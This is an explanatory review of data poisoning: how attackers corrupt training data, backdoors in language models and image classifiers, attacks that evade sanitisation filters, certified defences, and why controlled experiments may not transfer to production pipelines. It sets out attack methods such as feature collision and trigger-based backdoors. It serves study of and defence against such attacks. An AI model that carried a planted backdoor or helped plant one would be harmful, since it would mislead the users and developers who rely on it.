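# Data poisoning of training data: what controlled experiments show about production systems

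## What data poisoning is and how a production pipeline differs from a test dataset

Data poisoning is adding or altering training data so that a system trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data. A poisoned spam filter may let certain junk mail through. A poisoned language model may produce gibberish when its input contains a particular phrase, or favour one car maker over another.

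Such attacks are possible because a modern spam filter learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. The developer collects many emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate" and runs an algorithm that adjusts the filter's parameters (its internal numbers) until its output agrees with most of the labels. Large language models learn in a similar way, except that the correct answers come from the text itself. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters according to how far off the prediction was. In both cases the system's behaviour comes largely from the examples, so someone who can change enough of them can change the behaviour without access to the developer's code or computers.

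Data poisoning is older than today's chatbots. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that Nelson and colleagues devised in 2008 against SpamBayes, a filter that scores an email by how often its words have appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail. The attacker sends junk mail full of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter trains on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, and begins to treat everyday words as evidence of spam. It then sends legitimate mail to the junk folder, which makes it useless to its owner.

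### How poisoning differs from attacks on a finished model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary for this field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they take place. Poisoning takes place during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a finished model an input crafted to make it err, such as a slightly altered image. Indirect prompt injection also targets a finished model. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that a language model will read while answering a user's question. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they retrieve documents at run time and add them to the user's question.

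An attacker can use a comment on a web page for prompt injection or data poisoning. In prompt injection, an assistant opens the page and obeys an instruction in the comment, so the site owner can stop the attack by deleting it. In poisoning, a crawler copies the page into a training corpus, and a model trained on that corpus repeats the comment's claim. Deleting the comment doesn't change the trained model, so the developer may have to retrain it.

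Data poisoning also differs from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes a model's parameters directly or supplies a doctored model for others to build on.

### What attackers want

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish three aims of data poisoning and illustrate them with a system that reads road signs. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants general damage and poisons the data to make the system misread many ordinary signs, for instance by taking stop signs for speed limits. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and point out that developers can usually detect it because the standard accuracy figures drop.

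Targeted poisoning has a narrower aim. The attacker wants the model to make an error on one chosen input, or a small set of inputs, without changing its behavior on others. The attacker alters only the training data, not the inputs themselves.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the input. For example, an attacker might add training pictures of stop signs that carry a small sticker and the label "speed limit". The trained system then reads clean stop signs correctly but misreads those with the sticker. Ordinary tests contain no stickers, so they can miss the backdoor. The attacker must also get the trigger into the input after training. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. With language models, an innocent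 user might type the trigger, but only if the attacker chose a phrase that people use.

Attacks on language models do not always fit these categories. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour Citroën over Renault without a trigger. This effect is broader than one chosen error but much narrower than general damage, so it is best treated as a targeted attack on a topic.

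Every poisoning study has to state its threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker who knows the training set and the learning algorithm can tailor the poison to them. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to guess or develop the poison on a substitute model.

Clean-label poison consists of examples whose labels still look correct to a human checker. It matters when the attacker supplies the data but someone else labels it. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or another outside method assigns the label.

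### How researchers measure an attack

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails, and an attacker planted 50 of them. The poison count, the number of poisoned examples, is 50. The poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training data, is 0.5% when measured in examples. If each planted email is 400 tokens long and each of the others is 200, the poison makes up 20,000 of 2,010,000 tokens, so the rate measured in tokens is about 1%. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit.

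The planted emails are meant to create a backdoor that lets through any junk mail containing a certain odd phrase. Testers send 200 junk emails with the phrase, and 80 reach the inbox. The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted, is 40%. If an unpoisoned filter would have mistakenly passed 6 of the same 200 emails, the poison accounts for 37 of those 40 percentage points. The testers also send 1,000 ordinary emails without the phrase, and the filter sorts 970 correctly, so its accuracy on clean inputs is 97%. They compare this with an unpoisoned filter's accuracy to see whether routine checks would reveal the attack.

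The number of attempts allowed can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. If each version of a junk email has an independent 40% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who sends one version succeeds 40% of the time. With three versions and the same filter, the rate rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³) if getting at least one version through counts as success.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same number of poisoned documents can produce very different poisoning rates in language models. Its 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the rate differed by a factor of more than 20 even though the attacker's work was identical.

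Souly and colleagues also measured how precise a backdoor was by testing phrases that resembled the trigger but didn't match it. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, they reported the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is, rather than a success rate. Results from different studies are therefore not always on the same scale.

### The path from raw data to a deployed model

A production pipeline is the whole process of getting data for a deployed system and training, checking, releasing and retraining it. The details vary by field, but the pipeline for a large language model includes most of the stages.

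A production pipeline begins with sources such as web pages, books and computer code, and later adds answers written by paid contractors. Traditional computer security tries to keep strangers out, but Goldblum and colleagues write that the makers of datasets often invite them in. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, or send it straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter.

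Developers then collect the data, and many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Wikipedia, the usual example in earlier work on poisoning, supplies 0.067%. A crawl can miss content that visitors see, because some sites block crawlers and Common Crawl stores each page as the server sends it, without the material that scripts load afterwards.

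Developers then curate the raw pages. Text extraction strips out menus and other boilerplate. In the open pipeline that Graf and colleagues used, rule-based filters then drop documents that are too short or too repetitive, a language filter keeps the English ones, and a classifier scores their quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that developers give more weight to sources they trust, such as Wikipedia and books, and remove duplicates by both web address and content. In some pipelines, another model paraphrases the text before training. These steps are meant to improve the data, and none of the standard filters is designed to detect attacks, although they may remove poison by accident.

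Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, uses the remaining data. It is rarely a single uniform run. *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which document two fully open models, both list a middle phase and a further phase for longer texts.

Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. The model imitates sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), learns from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation) and receives rewards for good output (reinforcement learning). Each step brings in new data, which may weaken a planted behaviour but may also give an attacker another chance to insert poisoned data.

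Before release, the developer tests the model's abilities and safeguards. After release, other companies may fine-tune it again, connect it to their own documents or let it operate software, and users ask it questions that no tester thought of. Finally, a malware detector or spam filter may be retrained continuously on newly received samples, while a language model is replaced by a successor trained on new data. Retraining may bring in poison that missed the previous training set, or remove a backdoor that the previous version had.

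Outsiders can see only part of a production pipeline. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 language-model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The average release met 8.9 of them. Of the 27 releases that included the parameters but not the full training resources, five adequately described how the developers had acquired the data, and none gave enough information for others to reproduce the acquisition. A low score shows poor disclosure, not necessarily poor practice. The sample also excludes models that companies offer only as an online service. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) similarly states that the exact data mixture, the filtering steps and the list of rejected sources are often missing. Researchers studying curation therefore work mostly with the few open pipelines, and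 commercial ones may behave differently.

### What the usual experiment leaves out

Most of what we know about data poisoning comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers choose a fixed dataset, insert the poison, and train a model on it in a single run. They then measure how often the attack succeeds and how accurate the model is on clean inputs. Larger studies repeat this with different settings. Souly and colleagues, for instance, trained 72 models in their main experiment, but the poison was in each model's training data from the start, and they assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples at will.

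In a controlled experiment, researchers can attribute a change in behaviour to the poison because they control everything else. Controlled experiments also avoid harm. Graf and colleagues simulated their comments on copies of web pages because posting them on live sites could have hurt users. But the results describe only what happens once the poison is in the training set, under the training procedure used in the experiment.

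External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the study. A poisoning experiment has external validity for a production system to the extent that the attack would also work with that system's data, training and users.

Five questions separate the experiment from the production system:

1. Can the attacker get data in? Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because it requires control over the training process. Yet they also accept that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. The answer depends heavily on the source: anyone can write a comment on an open website, while a hospital's records are much harder to reach.
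2. Does the data survive curation? Graf and colleagues estimate the chance of this separately from the chance of placing the text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers related ground, with tests of poisoning tools already in circulation and of published poison sets against the filters of several pipelines.
3. Does the model learn the behaviour at this scale? A production model may be far larger than the experimental one and see far more clean data, in a different order and mixture.
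4. Does the behaviour persist? Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess whether their pretraining backdoors would outlast realistic post-training. A production model goes through that and perhaps several rounds of fine-tuning by other companies.
5. Does the trigger ever occur in use? In the experiment the testers supply it. Outside, the attacker must be able to send it to the system, or a user must happen to produce it. Where there is no trigger, what matters is whether people ask about the poisoned topic.

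An attack that depends on a backdoor has to pass all five, so a success rate of 100% on the third is weak evidence by itself of the danger to a system in use. The usual experiment may also understate the danger, because it normally gives the attacker one dataset and one chance, whereas a real attacker may be able to try many sources and wait for the next round of training.

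## What mathematical results guarantee, and under which assumptions

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, whereas an experiment can establish whether a particular attack works against a particular model. The proof holds only under stated assumptions about the attacker and the training procedure.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

The attacker moves first by choosing the poison, and the learner then trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Cinà and colleagues express many kinds of attack as one problem with two levels, known as bilevel optimisation:

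> maximise A(θ̂) over P, where θ̂ = arg min L(θ; D ∪ P) over θ

D is the clean training set, and P is the set of poisoned examples, whose size depends on the attacker's budget. The learner trains on both together, written D ∪ P. θ is the model's parameters, and L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. "Arg min" means the parameters with the lowest loss, so θ̂ is the trained model. A measures how well that model serves the attacker's goal, and could be the error on clean test examples for general damage or the attack success rate for a backdoor.

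Solving the problem takes a lot of computation because P affects A only through training. To score one candidate set of poison, the attacker has to train a model on it. To improve the set, the attacker needs to know how a small change in each poisoned example would move the trained parameters. The formula for this involves inverting the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. For the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained, the table would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries. Methods that avoid writing out the table are still slow. The formula also applies only when training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop training a language model before that.

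Attackers therefore take shortcuts. They can optimise the poison against a smaller substitute model and hope that it also works on the victim's model. If the victim only fine-tunes the last layer of an existing model, attackers can treat the other layers as fixed, which makes the inner training problem much smaller. They can also pick "decoy" parameters that perform badly, then search for poison that would make training produce those parameters. Many backdoor attacks, such as the one with stickers on stop signs, skip the optimisation.

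When an attack uses such shortcuts, its measured success is only a lower limit on what the best possible poison could achieve, so a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a better one.

### How partition aggregation certifies a prediction

A certified defence comes with a guarantee that no change to the training data below a stated size can alter a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain this guarantee by confining each training example to one small model:

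1. A hash function assigns each example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example's own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding or removing other examples never moves it.
2. The developer trains k separate models, one on each part.
3. All k models classify each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the gap between them by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, then m additions or removals cannot change the prediction as long as m is less than (a − b)/2. When m equals (a − b)/2, the two classes may tie, and the prediction then stays the same only if the tie-breaking rule favours the original winner.

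Suppose a developer splits the 39,209 images of a German traffic-sign dataset into 50 parts of about 784 images each and trains one model on each part. For one test image, 34 models vote "stop", 11 vote "speed limit" and 5 vote for other signs. "Stop" leads by 23 votes, so adding up to 11 images cannot change the prediction, whatever they contain. After 11 switched votes, "stop" would still lead by 23 to 22, but a twelfth would reverse the result. Eleven images are about 0.03% of the training set. An altered image counts as one removal and one addition, because the new version may be assigned to a different part, so the guarantee covers only five altered images.

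*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained without poison. The votes counted are those cast on the image with the trigger.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The tolerance in the table is the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

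| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Tolerance | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

With k models, the tolerance cannot exceed k/2. Splitting the training data into more parts raises that limit but leaves each model with less data. Digits are easy enough that 20 images per model are useful, but photographs are harder. The CIFAR-10 ensemble loses accuracy even with 50 parts.

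The tolerance also depends heavily on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can alter labels but not images, every model can safely learn visual features from the whole unlabelled dataset. Under that assumption, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificates for general attacks by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed pattern.

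### Removing outliers, and attacks that avoid removal

Data sanitisation is a defence that takes less computation. The developer deletes training examples that look unusual and trains one model on the rest. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much damage any attacker could do to a classifier protected this way. Their attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones, so "30% poison" means that the number of poisoned examples is 30% of the number of clean ones, or about 23% of the mixture.

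Their filters discard examples that lie too far from the centre of their class. For any fixed parameters θ, they calculate:

> bound = average loss on the clean data + ε × largest loss of any example that could pass the filter

An attacker does the most damage to a model with fixed parameters θ by placing all the poison at the single most harmful point the filter allows. Training picks the parameters with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned data combined, so the worst-case loss for any choice of θ is an upper bound on the trained model's loss. An algorithm then searches for the θ that gives the lowest bound. This bound limits test error, assuming that the model does about as well on new data as on the clean training data and that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter.

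Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which no real developer knows. They certified that error in telling the digits 1 and 7 apart would stay below 7% even with 30% poison. For photographs of dogs and fish, the limit was 10%. The same kind of filter was much less effective on IMDB film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many ways to do damage without placing poison far from the centre.

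A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the estimated centres far enough to raise the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. With 5% or less, the digit classifier remained safe.

The same three researchers later designed attacks to evade sanitisation. They tested five common filters, based on distance from the class centre, position along the line between the two centres, training loss, the main directions of variation in the data, and distance to the nearest neighbours. These filters had stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried. For the new attacks, they concentrated the poison in a few places, so that each poisoned example had close neighbours and looked normal, and searched only among examples that the filters would accept. With 3% poison, the attacks raised a linear spam classifier's error from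 3% to 24% and the error on IMDB from 12% to 29%. An attack using the Hessian took 286 minutes to raise the spam classifier's error to 17%, while one using decoy parameters took 27 seconds.

These attacks are consistent with the earlier bounds, which had already shown text to be vulnerable, and they did less harm on the two image tasks. They show that stopping old attacks is poor evidence that a data filter will stop new ones. However, the attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the training method and the test set. Without the test set, the strongest attack still gave the spam filter a 19% error rate. The data filter based on training loss greatly reduced the damage when the developer used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected.

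In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that a successful backdoor attack on labelled data must leave a statistical dependence between the poisoned and the clean data, and that a test can detect this dependence in a practical amount of computing time. The result holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. In experiments on traffic signs and CIFAR images, the test's error rates were close to those of the best existing detectors.

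However, the test is formally guaranteed only to do better than guessing. The guarantee assumes that the order of the clean examples carries no information and that the data source was clean at some earlier time. A company that checks updates to a curated dataset might meet the second condition, but one that crawls the open web has no version it knows to be clean.

### Whether the poisoning rate or the poison count matters

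*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that the amount of poison the best possible defence can withstand depends on how much data the task requires. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For a task that needs 1,000 examples, a set of one million could tolerate on the order of 1,000 poisoned ones. The intuition is that with more poison than this, a random sample just large enough to learn from would probably contain some.

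Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple tasks but not in general. If it is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find learners that need less data. Better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) doubled partition aggregation's certified tolerance on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs.

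One proof concerns pure memorisation, where each input has its own unrelated answer. In this setting, the number of examples an attacker has to change is only about the number that mention the chosen input. An obscure fact would therefore be much easier to poison than a common one, however large the dataset is.

For a given task, the conjecture puts the tolerable share of poisoned data at about 1/n, however large the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues found that backdoor success in language models depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share. The two are compatible because the conjecture describes the best possible defence, and the models in that study had none.

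Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. They assume the attacker does not see the training data but knows its size, the training method and some limits on the inputs and outputs. For neural networks, the attacker also needs to know how sharply the trained model's output can change near the poisoned example.

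In the linear classifier, the poisoned example is a list of numbers pointing in a random direction, with length r. It pulls the model towards the attacker's label with a strength proportional to r². The n clean examples can pull back with a strength of at most nτRr, where R is the length of the longest clean example and τ limits how closely any of them lines up with the poison. The attack succeeds if r is slightly greater than nτR, so a single poisoned example is enough, but the length it needs grows with the dataset. With 10,000 clean examples, τ = 0.1 and R = 1, the poisoned example would have to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean example.

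A simple length filter would catch such an example, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their analysis. Much shorter poison also worked in their experiments. If the clean data are zero in some direction, such as a pixel that is always black, the required length no longer depends on the size of the dataset. The method has no obvious counterpart in text, because an attacker can choose words but cannot make one of them 1,000 times as large.

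General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. This is surprising, because in a smooth model trained to its optimum, the damage from a small share of poison should be proportional to ε². The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change in the model's parameters barely raises it.

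Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to rare, extreme examples that carry much of the useful signal. In a simplified regression model with one typical setting, damage scales with the poisoning rate raised to an exponent of 1 when data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters, and 0.5 when data and parameters grow in proportion. Cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth would therefore reduce the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second. These exact results apply to the simplified model. Applying them to language models requires further assumptions, and the experiments used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do.

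So the answer depends on the attacker's aim. Adding clean data should reduce general damage but may leave a backdoor unchanged.

### Using a certificate in a production pipeline

Partition aggregation is practical because the developer doesn't need clean data to use it. The developer counts the votes of models trained on the data at hand. If an attacker added no more examples than the vote margin allows, the clean data would have produced the same prediction. But Steinhardt and colleagues need the clean data to calculate their bounds. They recommend using the bounds to compare defences at the design stage, not to guarantee a deployed system. The bounds also require a convex loss, one with no misleading local minima, which rules out neural networks.

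The certificate applies only if the developer trains exactly as the proof describes. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds so that the same data always produced the same model. A spam filter or malware detector could work this way, since its output is a label that models can vote on. Training a large language model this way would be prohibitively expensive. The number of poisoned examples tolerated cannot exceed half the number of models, so covering the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would take at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agreed.

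Ordinary steps in the pipeline can also violate the proof's assumptions. If all k models start from the same pretrained model, poison in that model can change every vote. If the developer removes near-duplicates before splitting the data, one planted page may displace a clean page that would have gone to another part, so a single addition counts as two changes.

Finally, the attacker's budget, meaning the number of examples they can add, is an assumption. A margin of 11 examples protects a prediction against any attacker who can add 11 or fewer, but not necessarily against one who sends a spam filter 12 emails. The budget has to come from measurements of the data source, because no theorem provides it.

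## Experiments on image classifiers: how results change with the test setup

A typical poisoning experiment on images uses CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels square and fall into ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The attack often targets a single picture chosen in advance. Researchers keep the neural network small because every attempt needs a new training run, and measuring the success rate reliably takes many attempts.

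This setup is still the usual one. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), which introduces a backdoor attack, by default trains ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and poisons five of the 50,000 training images (0.01%). *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences relied on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

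### How feature collision works

Most layers of an image classifier convert the picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer then draws boundaries between the classes in the space of those features. Two pictures can look quite different to a person and still have almost the same features, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built a clean-label attack on this fact. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to take one particular photograph of a fish for a dog:

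1. The attacker picks the fish photograph as the target, t, and an ordinary photograph of a dog as the base, b.
2. Starting from b, the attacker makes small changes to the pixels until the features of the altered picture, p, nearly match those of the fish.
3. A human checker sees a dog in p and labels it "dog", and p enters the training set.
4. During training, the last layer moves its boundary so that p falls on the dog side. The fish has nearly the same features as p, so it tends to end up on the dog side too.

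The second step solves this problem:

> p = arg min ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖² over x

f(x) stands for the features of picture x. The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's, and the second is small when the poison's pixels are close to the base's. β sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker doesn't alter the target or need to see the training data, but does need to know f. It is plausible that the attacker would know f when a developer takes a published network and retrains only its last layer.

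Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of a published network on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture, and repeated this for 1,099 targets. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, while accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They point out that this task was unusually favourable to the attack because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit them all, including the poisoned one.

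The attack became much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10. The earlier layers adjusted their features until the poison no longer resembled the target, and a single poisoned picture had no effect. To prevent this, they blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base pictures. About 60% of attacks meant to make the network classify a bird as a dog then succeeded.

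Two pictures with nearly the same features in one network may have different features in another, so an attack that relies on this match can fail when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this with an attack called convex polytope. The attacker makes several poisoned pictures whose features surround the target's, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. If a linear last layer puts all the poisoned pictures in one class, it must put the target there too.

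### What happened when researchers changed the setup

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested how much such results depend on the original experimental conditions. They re-created the feature collision and convex polytope attacks and two backdoor attacks. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts pictures slightly and adds a small patch as the trigger. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisoned training pictures contain no visible patch, but their features match those of pictures with the patch.

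Schwarzschild and colleagues first tested the four attacks in setups close to the originals, using 50, 5, 500 and 800 poisoned images. They ran 100 trials per attack, choosing the target, the classes and one of ten trained networks at random each time. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope had used 30 and 50 trials, always on the same classes. They then changed one condition at a time. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with one set of poison per trial and a standard error of about five percentage points or less.

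| Change to the original setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Common optimiser, normalisation and augmentation | 51 | 19 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| No pixel changed by more than 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
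| Network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target picture flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | – | – |

The 88 in the ResNet-18 row and the 86 in the row for unknown networks repeat the baseline because the original tests already met those conditions. The paper's appendix gives 12% instead of 19% for convex polytope with the common optimiser.

The changes in the second row are routine for developers of image classifiers, who usually train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), rescale the pixel values and augment the data with randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used another optimiser, Adam. With Adam, rescaling and augmentation alone cut the success rate of feature collision to 42% and that of convex polytope to 37%. Also switching to SGD reduced convex polytope's success rate further but not feature collision's,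 so the optimiser did not cause the drop for feature collision.

The pixel limit matters because a clean-label attack has to get past a human checker. Feature collision originally had no fixed limit, and in one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, it made a picture of a cat unrecognisable. With a limit of 8, a value common in research on evasion attacks, the attack mostly failed.

Three of the attacks came from studies of transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an existing network to a new task. In the original experiments, the data for the new task overlapped with the data the network had already trained on. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pretrained a network on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and adapted it to CIFAR-10, the success rate of the feature collision attack fell to 16%. The convex polytope attack's success rate rose to 100%, so a more realistic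 setup does not always weaken an attack.

Feature collision worked on only 7% of flipped targets. Flipping an image is a milder change than photographing the same object on another day, and an attacker who wants a system to miss a particular car can't know exactly which image of it the system will receive.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a common benchmark that combined the stricter conditions, and added two newer attacks. Bullseye Polytope refines the convex polytope attack. Witches' Brew, also known as gradient matching, chooses poison that pushes the network's parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would.

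When the network was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, none of the four older attacks succeeded in more than 3% of trials, even with 500 poisoned images. Witches' Brew averaged 26%. Its success rate was 45% on the network used to prepare the poison but 8% on VGG11, an older design. In transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network and 8.5% of the time otherwise.

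When victim networks were trained from scratch, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 44% of trials on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, and in 2.3% on the smaller CIFAR-10. The 44% figure comes from only 25 trials, so its standard error is about ten points. The victim on TinyImageNet had the same architecture as the attacker's network, but that can't explain the gap, because the attack succeeded in only 3% of CIFAR-10 trials when the architectures matched. In transfer learning, it succeeded in every trial when the attacker knew the victim's network and in 10.5% when the attacker did not.

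### Why a percentage is a poor measure of the attacker's effort

Most studies state the attacker's budget as a share of the training set. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), for instance, gives its attacker access to a fraction ρ of the images. To see whether that is enough to compare attacks, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1% of examples and varied the size of the training set. These are the success rates in per cent:

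| Training images | Poison count | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

The results in each column change with the number of images, so the percentage poisoned is not the only factor that matters. Convex polytope looks like the best attack in a study with 500 images and the worst in one with 50,000. The clean-label backdoor is nearly useless up to 20,000 images, then becomes the strongest of the four.

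The number of poisoned images can't replace the percentage either, since the convex polytope attack got weaker as that number rose from 5 to 500. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models, the number of poisoned samples predicted success better than the percentage did, but those experiments all tested backdoor attacks under similar training conditions. Studies of image classifiers have to report both the number of poisoned images and the size of the training set.

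Clean-label attacks are also limited by class size, because the poisoned pictures normally have to come from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict. Abad and colleagues note that poisoning a whole class in CIFAR-100 poisons only 1% of the dataset. In ImageNet-1K the figure is about 0.1%, so they could not reach the poisoning rates they used for other attacks.

A real attacker would rarely control a whole class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 pictures. Someone who controlled 10% of one class in a 1,000-class dataset would control 0.01% of the whole. The search was a small check of one search engine and didn't cover attackers who control several sources, but 0.01% is far below the 1% or 5% that many experiments use.

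### How much success varies between targets

Schwarzschild and colleagues chose targets at random so that nobody could make an attack look more effective by picking easy ones, but an average over random targets can still mislead. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran gradient matching against 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1% of the training examples and tried to get each plane misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs for each combination of plane and class.

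The average success rate was 79%, but few combinations were close to that average. The attack worked in all eight runs for 59% of the combinations, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which pictures would be hard to target without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each one classified a picture correctly during training. Pictures that the networks got right early and consistently were harder targets. For each of the ten classes, they attacked the 50 most and 50 least consistently classified pictures, which required 72,000 runs. For pictures of planes, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time against the consistent ones and 94% of the time against the inconsistent ones.

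The second figure may not be entirely due to poisoning, because in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and class, a clean network already gave the answer the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues removed those cases from a later, finer analysis.

Adding more poison helped only modestly against hard targets. In a separate test on ten hard and ten easy pictures, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate on the hard ones only from 64% to 73%. On the easy ones, the attack succeeded 70% of the time even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

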